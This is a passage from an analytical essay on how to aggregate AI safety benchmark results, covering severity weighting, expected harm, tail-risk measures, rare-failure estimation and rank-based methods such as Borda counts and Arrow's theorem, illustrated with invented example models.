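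Outsiders often have no second set of results to check against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. If a developer publishes the individual task scores, others can at least try a different λ.

The strongest protection is to commit to a rule before the results exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to do this for unreleased models. After a pilot on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for including future models on March 25, 2026. They then tested the six qualifying models that came out later. A safety benchmark could register the unit, the direction, the centre, the list of tasks and λ in the same way, and for λ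 it should register a number rather than a fitting method.

The commitment should also cover earlier trials and the handling of unusual responses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which models they used during development. An evaluator who tried twenty values of λ on last year's models should report that too. The template also requires rules for malformed, refused or filtered responses, since excluding them, retrying them or counting them separately can substantially change the results. In a safety test, those choices change the violation rates before they are transformed.

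Committing to a rule in advance lets developers train their models to score well on it if they know what it is. An evaluator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the rule beforehand and reveal λ only after the tests, when the hash would prove that the rule hadn't changed. But developers would then know the rule, so the evaluator would need a new one for the next round, and scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

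## Whether large harms should be compressed

An evaluator who has a severity for each kind of violation can apply the modulus transformation to the severities instead of the violation rates. This can have a much larger effect, because severities can differ by a factor of a million. Here are two more invented models, called C and D but unrelated to the pair in the example about repeated attempts:

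| Kind of violation | Severity | log(1 + severity) | Model C's rate | Model D's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0.69 | 10% | 20% |
| Serious | 100 | 4.62 | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophic | 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| **Expected harm** | | | **105.1** | **20.2** |
| **Expected log harm** | | | **0.30** | **0.60** |

The totals assume one request of each kind. C's expected harm is 0.1 + 5 + 100 = 105.1 units and D's is 0.2 + 10 + 10 = 20.2, so D is about five times safer. If the evaluator replaces each severity with log(1 + severity), which is the modulus transformation at λ = 0, C looks twice as safe as D. Catastrophic violations supply 95% of C's expected harm but less than 0.5% of its transformed total. C still looks safer at λ = 0.5, and the order changes at λ ≈ 0.69. (Models A and B also tied near 0.69, but that is a coincidence.)

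### The argument against compression

The case for leaving severities alone has three premises:

1. Severity is in units of harm, so one violation with a severity of 100 is as bad as 100 violations with a severity of 1.
2. The harms from separate violations add up.
3. The safer model is the one with the lower expected harm.

The evaluator should therefore multiply each rate by its severity and add the results. According to the table, one catastrophic violation is as bad as 10,000 serious ones, but after compressing the severities with a logarithm, it counts as only three. Suppose one model commits only catastrophic violations and another commits only serious ones. With the compressed severities, the first model scores as safer even though it does more harm whenever the second model's rate is between 3 and 10,000 times the first's. Any transformation that changes the ratio between two severities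 will misrank some pairs of models in this way, and the modulus transformation changes those ratios at every λ except 1.

Anyone who wants to compress severities therefore has to reject a premise or argue that expected harm is too hard to estimate.

### Guessed severities

Nobody has measured the harm of an AI-assisted catastrophe, so a severity of 1,000,000 may be little more than a guess. That uncertainty is often a reason to use a higher number rather than to compress the severity in case it is too high. The expected-harm sum requires the mean of the severities a violation might have, and when the possibilities have a long right tail, the mean is well above the median.

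The mean of a log-normal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. With σ = 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and 84% of the values lie below the mean. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the median, which understates the expected harm by the same factor. This error would cancel in a comparison of models if σ were the same for every kind of violation. But evaluators probably know more about minor harms, which would make σ smaller for them, and with σ = 0.5 the mean is only 1.13 times the median.

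A more useful question is how wrong the guess would have to be to change whether C or D is safer. They have the same expected harm when a catastrophic violation has a severity of about 57,000, so D is safer unless the guess of 1,000,000 is at least about 18 times too high. An evaluator who doubts the guess can publish this break-even value or use a lower severity. Taking logarithms also lowers the severity, but less explicitly. It gives a catastrophic violation the same weight, relative to a serious one, as a severity of 300 would.

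A typical loss can easily take the place of an expected one, as happens in an estimate by Yu and colleagues of what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform. They rounded each input to a power of ten, or to half a power:

| Input | Estimate | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that make GPT-4 Turbo violate copyright | 0.6% | 10^(−2) |
| Share of user queries that are jailbreak attempts | 1% | 10^(−2) |
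| Share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 10^(−3) |
| Queries per year, from 1,000 daily users | 3.65 million | 10^6.5 |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | 10^4.5 |

The product is 10^4, or about $10,000 a year. The damages figure is the average of the logarithms of 202 US court awards, converted back to dollars. Two standard deviations below and above that average on the log scale correspond to $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards are log-normal, σ is about 2.3 and the mean award is about $400,000, which is 13 times the figure in the table. The expected loss is then about $130,000 a year. Yu and colleagues say they wanted to describe typical conditions, not the worst case, and they offer the calculation only as an illustration. But they call the result an expected liability, which has to include the rare large awards.

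### Unstable and infinite means

Even with good data, a few large incidents can make the average severity unstable. If severities are log-normal with σ = 2, the average of 100 incidents has a standard error equal to 73% of the true mean. The average of the logarithms is much more stable, but converting it back to the original scale estimates the median severity rather than the mean.

Logarithms can still help as an intermediate step. The evaluator can calculate the mean m and the variance s² of the logarithms and then estimate the mean severity as e^(m + s²/2). In the same example, this estimate has a standard error of about 35%, roughly half the earlier figure. It still estimates expected harm, so it doesn't conflict with the argument above. However, it assumes that severities are log-normal and will be too low if the real tail is fatter.

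The mean harm may also be infinite, as many estimates of the tail index for cyber losses imply. Expected harm can't rank two models if it is infinite for both. The average of log(1 + X) is finite for any power-law tail, but it isn't very informative. If P(X > t) = (1 + t)^(−a), this average is 1/a. With a = 1.5, the mean harm is 2 and the average logarithm is 0.67. With a = 0.7, the mean harm is infinite and the average logarithm is 1.43, so a harm with an infinite mean looks only about twice as bad as one with a mean of 2.

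Real harm has some upper limit, so an evaluator can cap the severities and repeat the comparison with several caps. If the severities of catastrophic violations by C and D follow the same fat-tailed distribution, these violations dominate both totals as the cap rises. C's expected harm then approaches ten times D's, because C commits catastrophic violations ten times as often. Once the cap is high enough, its exact value hardly affects the ranking. An infinite mean is a reason to measure the catastrophic rates more carefully, but compression makes those rates almost irrelevant to the comparison.

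### Ratings that may already be logarithms

Few benchmarks measure severity in units of harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, most of which rely on pass-or-fail rates, and found only 36 that distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those justify their levels, for example by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The others rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Readers then can't tell whether a 5 means slightly more harm than a 4 or a hundred times more.

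Each of the middle levels of MIT FutureTech's scale stands for about a hundred times as much harm as the level below. When a scale's levels are spaced this way, the ratings are already logarithms of harm and the first premise is false. The evaluator should then convert them back to amounts of harm before averaging.

*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific questions, treats its severity ratings as quantities. It gives each response a score of

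H · R · (E + N)/8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E measures how easily someone could carry out the instructions, and N measures how much risk they add to what is already available, both from 1 to 4. Five level-1 responses with top marks for E and N therefore have the same total score as one level-5 response with top marks. If each level meant a hundredfold increase in harm, it would take 100 million level-1 responses to equal the harm of one level-5 response. A level-5 response with E + N = 3 scores 1.9, slightly less than the 2 for a level-2 response with top marks.

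An evaluator who can't say how much harm each severity level represents can still use the order of the levels. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared the severity of each prompt with that of its response, using human labels of safe, low, medium or high. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. These percentages don't depend on how much worse "high" is than "medium", so they also don't measure how much harm the 3% could do.

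### Whether large accidents should count for more

The third premise treats a single accident with 1,000 deaths as no worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Some safety regulators disagree, but they give large accidents more than proportional weight, which is the opposite of compression. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a limit on the yearly probability of an accident with at least n deaths:

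P(N ≥ n) ≤ C/n^α

C is a constant, and α determines how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. With α = 1, which engineers call risk-neutral, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch criterion for a hazardous industrial site has C = 0.001 and α = 2. It allows an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years.

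In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues write that one reason for the stricter rule is that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, while a large one can shock a nation. They also ranked Dutch flood-prone areas with α = 2 and α = 1 to test how much the exponent matters. With α = 2, Zuid-Holland has the second-highest risk, because a flood there would kill an estimated 1,566 people on average. But the yearly chance of a flood there is only 1 in 10,000, so expected deaths are about 0.16 a year, the seventh-highest of the eight areas listed. With α = 1, the same eight areas remained at the top, but in a somewhat different order.

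Another Dutch proposal limits the sum of the expected number of deaths per year and three standard deviations. The TU Delft textbook compares a system that has a 1% chance per year of killing one person with one that has a 0.01% chance of killing 100. Both have an expected 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, so the totals are about 0.3 and 3. (The textbook gives 0.1 for both standard deviations because its variance formula omits a factor of 100 in the second case.) The rule doesn't work for the fattest tails, those with a tail index below 2, because their standard deviation is infinite.

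British regulators have been more sceptical. The UK's Health and Safety Executive had proposed a limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years, according to *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O’Donnell, 2009). A literature review for the agency found little evidence that society objects to large accidents as such. People did care about dread, who was to blame and whether an accident was a sign of further danger. On balance, opinion favoured letting officials consider the size of accidents when making decisions, but leaving any extra weight for it out of the numerical estimate. O’Donnell also warns that such a weight could reward developers for splitting up their plans. If the weight is the square of the number of people at risk, one development with 100 people counts as 10,000, while ten with ten people each count as 1,000 in total.

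Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people judge catastrophic risks. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two loss distributions with the same mean, and found more evidence against people having this preference than for it.

These findings weaken the case for squaring severities, but they don't show that policy should compress them. Under log(1 + deaths), a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people looks 100 times better than the certain death of one person, although the expected number of deaths is the same. An evaluator would need a reason for preferring the gamble so strongly. For C and D, squaring the severities increases D's advantage from a factor of five to a factor of ten, so D is safer under both the neutral and averse rules.

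### Measures that keep the tail visible

Several other measures show the risk of extreme harm without compressing it. The table applies some of them to C and D, again assuming equal numbers of each kind of request.

| Measure | Model C | Model D | Needs severities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of three requests | 105.1 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of requests | 701 | 134 | Yes |
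| Chance of a catastrophic violation in 10,000 requests of that kind | 63% | 9.5% | No |
| Catastrophic rate below a limit of 0.005% | No | Yes | No |

An estimate of expected harm is most useful with an interval around it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much extra damage cybercriminals could do with public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would occur without AI. The differences added up to $67.9 billion a year.

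This figure scales with Anterola and colleagues' baseline for current cybercrime damage. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying only the baseline across that interval gives a range from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The true uncertainty is larger, since most of the other inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own judgements and the model ignores any benefit from AI-assisted defence. But the whole range is far above their $1 billion reference point, so even a very uncertain estimate can support a decision.

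A total can still hide where the harm comes from. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware and similar attacks, most of which do little damage individually. Anterola and colleagues point out that crossing $1 billion a year in total is therefore different from causing a single $1 billion disaster. Publishing the harm for each type of attack alongside the total would show readers where the harm comes from.

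*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) calculates the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, known in finance as *conditional value at risk*, for eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. *SHARP* combines the ratings into a harm score H between 0 and 1 and converts it to −log(1 − H), with a tiny constant added inside the logarithm to keep the result finite. The logarithm measures how close a response is to the worst possible score, so it stretches the bad end of the scale instead of compressing it. Going from H = 0.9 to H = 0.99 adds as much as going from 0 to 0.9.

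| Model | Mean | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |

Ranking by the mean and by the worst 5% gives a different order for only one of the 55 pairs of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks slightly safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro by the mean and slightly less safe by the worst 5%. Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers, because resampling the prompts showed that some neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable.

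When failures are rare, the worst-5% average also gives no information beyond expected harm. If at least 95% of responses do no harm, the worst 5% contain all the harm, so their average is exactly 20 times the overall mean. C and D are close to this case. The two measures can diverge on the prompts in *SHARP* because the worst 5% account for only about 40% of total harm for the two models in the table.

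Extreme-value models describe only the largest losses. Malavasi and colleagues chose a high threshold u for cyber losses and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts above it:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + y/μ)^(−τ)

Here μ sets the scale and τ is the tail index. The formula gives the probability that a loss exceeds any given level, even when τ is below 1, which makes the mean infinite. With μ = $10 million and τ = 0.7, for example, about 4% of the losses above the threshold exceed it by more than $1 billion. An evaluator could compare models by how often they would cause a loss of that size, but AI incidents don't yet include enough large losses to fit the curve.

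### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

All of these measures depend on failures that may never occur in testing. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

Suppose an evaluator tests C and D with 1,000 catastrophic prompts each. There is a 90% chance that neither model fails once. If the evaluator then records both rates as zero and the other rates are correct, the expected harms are 5.1 for C and 10.2 for D, so C looks safer even without compression. But the upper bound on each catastrophic rate is 0.3%, which allows for an expected harm of about 3,000. The intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, which correctly reflects that the evaluator can't tell from this test which model is safer.

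With very few trials, the exact bound is better than 3/n. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 in a 32-step simulated network attack as below 0.05 because it failed in all ten attempts, but the exact 95% upper bound after ten failures is 26%.

Importance sampling can measure rare failures with fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a less safe version of a model by altering its internal activity, so that harmful outputs become more common. It samples responses from this version and weights them to estimate the original model's failure rate on a given prompt. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely from the less safe version counts as one-thousandth of a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to find the rare prompts that trigger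 severe behaviour. Even a test set that matches how often users ask each kind of question includes too few of these prompts to measure such failures well.

Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small test to wider use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later queries. Its extreme-value method gave forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. C's and D's catastrophic rates differ by a factor of ten, so such forecasts may not be precise enough to rank similar models, but they could still reveal a risk that the test recorded as zero.

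### Separate limits for catastrophic harm

An evaluator can also set a maximum rate for catastrophic violations and compare only the models that meet it. With a limit of 0.005%, D qualifies but C doesn't, however well C does on minor violations. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide whether a catastrophe is worth 10,000 or 100,000 serious violations.

Dutch flood engineers have combined limits in this way. According to a TU Delft textbook, they calculate three acceptable flood probabilities, based on the risk to each individual, the risk of many deaths and the economic costs, and apply the strictest. In the textbook's example, the individual limit applies where a flood would kill fewer than ten people, and the limit based on the risk of many deaths applies where it would kill many.

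AI law and company policies also single out the worst outcomes. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities are harder to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

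Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on the 32-step simulated attack. A model would need stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on its success rate was above zero. They chose this bound so that the result wouldn't depend on a single noisy run, but the exact bound they use is above zero after one success, so a single run can still trigger the requirement. Requiring at least two successes would avoid this but would miss more models that succeed only occasionally.

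Strict limits also take many trials to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a catastrophic rate is below 0.005% takes about 60,000 trials without a failure. Even D, whose true rate is a fifth of the limit, would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in that many trials. The evaluator would need a longer test that allowed a few failures, or a method such as importance sampling.

For some harms, nobody can yet estimate a meaningful rate. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for a numerical threshold. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend estimating probability and severity where possible, and using scenarios instead when the estimates would be too uncertain. The top tier would then be a fully realised scenario, such as a successful attack, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it.

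## Ranks, medians and trimmed means

An evaluator who can't justify any particular λ can ignore the sizes of the scores and combine only the order of the models on each task, which gives a *rank aggregate*. The usual methods come from voting theory, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates.

### Four ways to combine ranks

Here are three new invented models, with their violation rates and their rank on each task:

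| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.0% (1st) | 1.1% (2nd) | 4% (3rd) |
| Privacy | 2% (1st) | 6% (2nd) | 9% (3rd) |
| Defamation | 1% (1st) | 5% (2nd) | 8% (3rd) |
| Fraud | 9% (3rd) | 4% (1st) | 6% (2nd) |
| Weapons | 30% (3rd) | 2% (1st) | 12% (2nd) |

- *Mean rank* is the average of a model's ranks. For B it is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6.
- The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model it beats on a task. B beats one model on three tasks and two models on the other two, so it has 7 points.
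- *Mean win rate* is the share of all comparisons with other models that a model wins. B wins 7 out of 10, or 70%.
- *Pairwise majority* compares two models at a time and prefers the one with the lower rate on more tasks. A beats B by three tasks to two.

| Aggregate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8.6% | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Borda count | 6 | 7 | 2 |
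| Mean win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If there are no ties, mean rank, the Borda count and mean win rate always put the models in the same order. With n tasks and m models, the Borda count is n(m − mean rank), and the mean win rate is the Borda count divided by n(m − 1). Pairwise majority can give a different order, and here it puts A first.

Copeland's method turns the results of majority contests into a ranking of all the models. It scores each model by contests won minus contests lost, so A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares it with other methods.

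HELM's original language-model benchmark ranks models by mean win rate, according to *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023). HELM Safety averages the scores instead.

### Choices that stop mattering

Any transformation that keeps the order of the models on a task also keeps their ranks, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose λ, the unit or the added constant. Using a different λ for each task, or subtracting a baseline from every model's score on a task, makes no difference either. In the table, C looks safer than A by the plain mean, but A looks safer by the modulus mean at λ = 0 (4.2% against 7.4%). All four rank aggregates put A ahead of C whichever version of the scores the evaluator uses.

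Ranks can also stay the same when an automated judge makes errors. Suppose a judge catches every violation on the weapons task but wrongly flags 38% of safe responses, about the share in MLCommons' jailbreak test. The expected measured rates are then 56.6% for A and 39.2% for B. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 17, which reduces the influence of weapons on the plain mean, but B still ranks ahead of A. This robustness depends on the judge making errors equally often for every model.

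Some rank aggregates may also be harder for developers to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for it to reach first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needs 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the plain mean and 12 under either the median score or pairwise majority. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the median model needs 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the plain mean.

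An invented example suggests why. Suppose a 24-task benchmark ranks models by the share of rivals they beat on each task, averaged over all tasks. The leader averages 95% and a middling model 50%. If training on a task moves the middling model to first place there, it must train on 22 tasks to overtake the leader. If the benchmark instead uses mean scores, and the leader averages 70% correct answers and the middling model 40%, raising the score to 100% on 13 tasks is enough. A perfect score is 30 percentage points above the leader's average, while first place on a task is only 5 points above the leader's average under the rank-based method.

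Evaluators who use ranks still have to decide how to group prompts into tasks. The earlier model with violation rates of 1, 1, 1 and 29% beats its rival on three of four tasks when the evaluator groups the prompts by hazard, but can lose on all four when the grouping is by jailbreaking technique. HELM groups 40 datasets into 16 scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues simulated other choices of datasets by resampling and found that neighbouring models near the top switched places 22% of the time with HELM's grouping, but 14% when every dataset counted separately.

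### The cost of ignoring size

A leads B by 0.1 percentage points on hate speech and trails by 28 points on weapons, but a majority vote between them counts both results equally. A's developer also has little reason to fix the weapons problem gradually, because cutting the violation rate from 30% to 13% would prevent more than half of the violations but still leave A last on that task.

Random error can decide the close votes. If each task has 1,000 prompts, A leads on hate speech by a single violation, 10 against 11. If the measured rates are the true ones, B would beat A on a repeat of that task about 37% of the time, and would then win the majority contest by three tasks to two. The models would tie on the task about 9% of the time. A gap of 0.1 percentage points would reach two standard errors only with about 83,000 prompts per model. Random error on this task hardly affects the comparison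 of plain means, where B leads by five percentage points.

Evaluators could treat small differences as ties, but their choice of margin would again depend on the scale. A margin can also produce inconsistent results. With a margin of one percentage point, rates of 2.0% and 2.8% tie, as do 2.8% and 3.6%, but 2.0% ranks ahead of 3.6%.

A rare catastrophic failure counts as only one lost task. In the earlier example with severities of 1, 100 and 1,000,000, the model with five times the expected harm had lower rates of minor and serious violations, so it would win a majority contest by two to one. It would still win if its catastrophic rate were a thousand times its rival's instead of ten times. If a short test found no catastrophic violations by either model, they would tie on that task.

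Using ranks instead of scores tends to help a model with a few terrible results and many good ones, and to hurt one with a few excellent results and many mediocre ones. Model A has uneven results, and it ranks higher than C under the Borda count but lower by the plain mean. On *MTEB-BR* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese text embeddings with 93 models, the models that lose places under Borda also have uneven results, though the two methods disagree on only about 4.5% of pairs of models.

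### How a third model can change the leader

Suppose the evaluator had tested only A and B. A wins three tasks and B wins two, so the Borda count is 3 for A and 2 for B. When the evaluator adds C, the points change:

| Tasks | Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, privacy, defamation | A, B, C | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Fraud, weapons | B, C, A | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
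| **Total** | | **6** | **7** | **2** |

B now leads, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. On fraud and weapons, C's rates fall between A's and B's, so A now ranks two places below B on each task. On the other three tasks, C comes last, so A still ranks one place above B.

C loses to B on every task, as a smaller version of B might. Perlitz and colleagues point out that developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, which gives the largest one extra wins. They found that HELM's top two models switched places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker relative of one of them. B's developer could exploit this by submitting five weaker versions that each placed as C does, which would put B ahead of A by 27 points to 18. Mean win rate's resistance to rigging assumes a fixed list of models, so it doesn't protect against this tactic.

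Adding models can also make the ranks more informative. With only A and B, the ranks can't show that the gap on weapons is larger than the gap on hate speech. But if 100 other models had rates spread evenly up to 40% on every task, A's 28-point deficit on weapons would put it about 70 places behind B, while its lead on hate speech would put it one place ahead.

A model's rank on a task is 1 plus the number of models with lower rates. Mean rank is therefore also an average of transformed scores, but the transformation depends on which other models are in the comparison. The transformation is steep where many models have similar rates and flat where few do. An evaluator who uses mean rank doesn't have to choose λ but does have to choose which models to include.

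Statistical tests can have the same problem. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, examined a common test that compares two algorithms by their mean ranks among all the algorithms in a study. In one example, two algorithms have accuracies of 50% and 80% on ten datasets and the reverse on ten others, so their average accuracies are equal. Tested alone, they show no difference (p = 1). When three more algorithms are added, the original two have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5, and the difference is significant.

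Extra algorithms can also hide a real difference between two algorithms. In another example, a test that uses only the two algorithms has a 94% chance of detecting the difference, while the mean-rank test has less than a 5% chance because the pool includes three much better algorithms.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared. The *sign test* counts how many tasks each one wins. The tasks don't need a common scale, but the test often misses real differences when there are few tasks. Winning all five of five tasks gives a two-sided p-value of 0.063, and with twelve tasks a model has to win ten to reach the usual 5% level.

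The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* is usually more sensitive. It ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks in favour of each model. A leads B by 0.1, 4 and 4 points on three tasks, and B leads A by 5 and 28 points on the other two. The ranks add up to 6 for A and 9 for B, which favours B but is far from significant. But this test compares the sizes of differences across tasks, so the scale matters again. After the modulus transformation at λ = 0, the sums are 8 for A and 7 for B.

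### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings avoids all problems of this kind. Suppose there are at least two tasks and at least three models. An aggregation rule must take every possible combination of task rankings and return a single consistent ranking, in which X being at least as safe as Y, and Y at least as safe as Z, implies that X is at least as safe as Z. Arrow's theorem states that no such rule meets all three of these conditions:

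- **Weak Pareto:** if every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task settles every comparison. A task would be a dictator if, whenever it ranked X above Y, the overall ranking did too, whatever the other tasks showed.

The Borda count violates independence even when the list of models stays the same. With C's actual rates, B leads A by 7 points to 6. If C's rates on fraud and weapons rose to 35%, C would be last on every task and A would lead B by 8 to 7.

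Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from HELM's results on formal logic questions, with accuracy, speed and output length as the voters. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Every model loses one contest, so there is no overall winner. The researchers searched different sets of three measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of 57 subjects.

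Ranking models by their weapons results alone would be consistent and independent of other models, but it would make the weapons task a dictator. That may be less objectionable in a benchmark than in an election, because fairness doesn't require tasks to be weighted equally. An evaluator who thinks weapons violations matter far more than all the others might choose such a rule.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. A plain mean also uses the sizes of the scores, and its comparison of A and B doesn't depend on C. The same is true of a modulus mean with a fixed λ, but if λ is refitted after C is added, the comparison can depend on C.

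A particular benchmark may also not need a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the task rankings have certain patterns. One is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be arranged in a line so that, for each task, models rank lower the further they are on either side of the top-ranked model.

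Safety tasks could produce single-peaked rankings if models differed mainly in how readily they refuse. Tests of harmful requests would favour the strictest models, tests of harmless requests would favour the most permissive, and a combined test would favour models in between. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures in the HELM data. In 1,426 of these combinations (41%), the rankings were single-peaked for all 57 subjects. Evaluators can run the same check on their own table before relying on majority voting.

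### Diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur but not how large they are. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree and how easily its overall ranking changes.

Their measure of *diversity* starts with each model's sum of ranks over all tasks. If the tasks agree, these sums are far apart. If the tasks disagree, the differences tend to cancel and the sums are close together. For n tasks and m models,

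diversity = 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m))

where Σ is the sum of the squared distances between the models' rank sums and the average rank sum. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if all the rank sums are equal. In the five-task table, the rank sums are 9, 8 and 13, with an average of 10. Σ is therefore 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72.

*Sensitivity* measures the largest change in ranking that Zhang and Hardt could produce by making changes that they consider irrelevant. They report it in two ways: the share of pairs of models that change order, and the largest move by any model as a share of the largest possible move. The irrelevant changes depend on the type of benchmark:

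- For benchmarks that rank models by mean win rate, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the set of lower-ranked models whose addition would most disturb the order at the top.
- For benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but is not expected to change their order.

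Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. For the seven benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 using pairs and 0.77 using the largest move. For the eleven that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The plots behind these numbers also include artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which probably strengthen the correlations.

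| Benchmark (averages scores) | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

More than half of the win-rate benchmarks had a largest move of at least 50%, so a model could fall from first place to the middle of the top group without any change in its own results.

OpenLLM's diversity is about as high as the average for six unrelated rankings, which is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. This may be partly because Zhang and Hardt analysed only its top 100 models. Among models with similar averages, those that do worse on some tasks must do better on others, so selecting them makes the task rankings differ more.

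Some link between diversity and sensitivity is unavoidable. If the models rank in the same order on every task, neither adding models nor shrinking the differences on a task can change the overall order. The sensitivity figures also describe the worst changes the search could find, not typical ones.

It is also debatable whether the changes are irrelevant for benchmarks that average scores. Randomising half the answers on a task has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight. An evaluator who chose the weights to reflect harm would consider that change relevant, but one who weighted tasks equally for lack of a better idea should worry if other weights would change the ranking. On OpenLLM, one model could move 45% of the way through the ranking even when every task kept at least half of its correct answers.

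This doesn't mean a safety benchmark should drop tasks whose rankings differ from those of the other tasks. Removing fraud and weapons from the five-task table would reduce the diversity to zero and make the ranking perfectly stable, with A in first place.

### Medians and trimmed means

Evaluators can also limit the influence of extreme scores without converting them to ranks. The *median* is the middle score. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. The *interquartile mean* is a trimmed mean that drops a quarter of the scores at each end. With five tasks, it gives full weight to the middle score, three-quarters weight to the scores on either side of it, and none to the highest and lowest.

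| Aggregate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 8.6% | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 4.0% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Interquartile mean | 3.8% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
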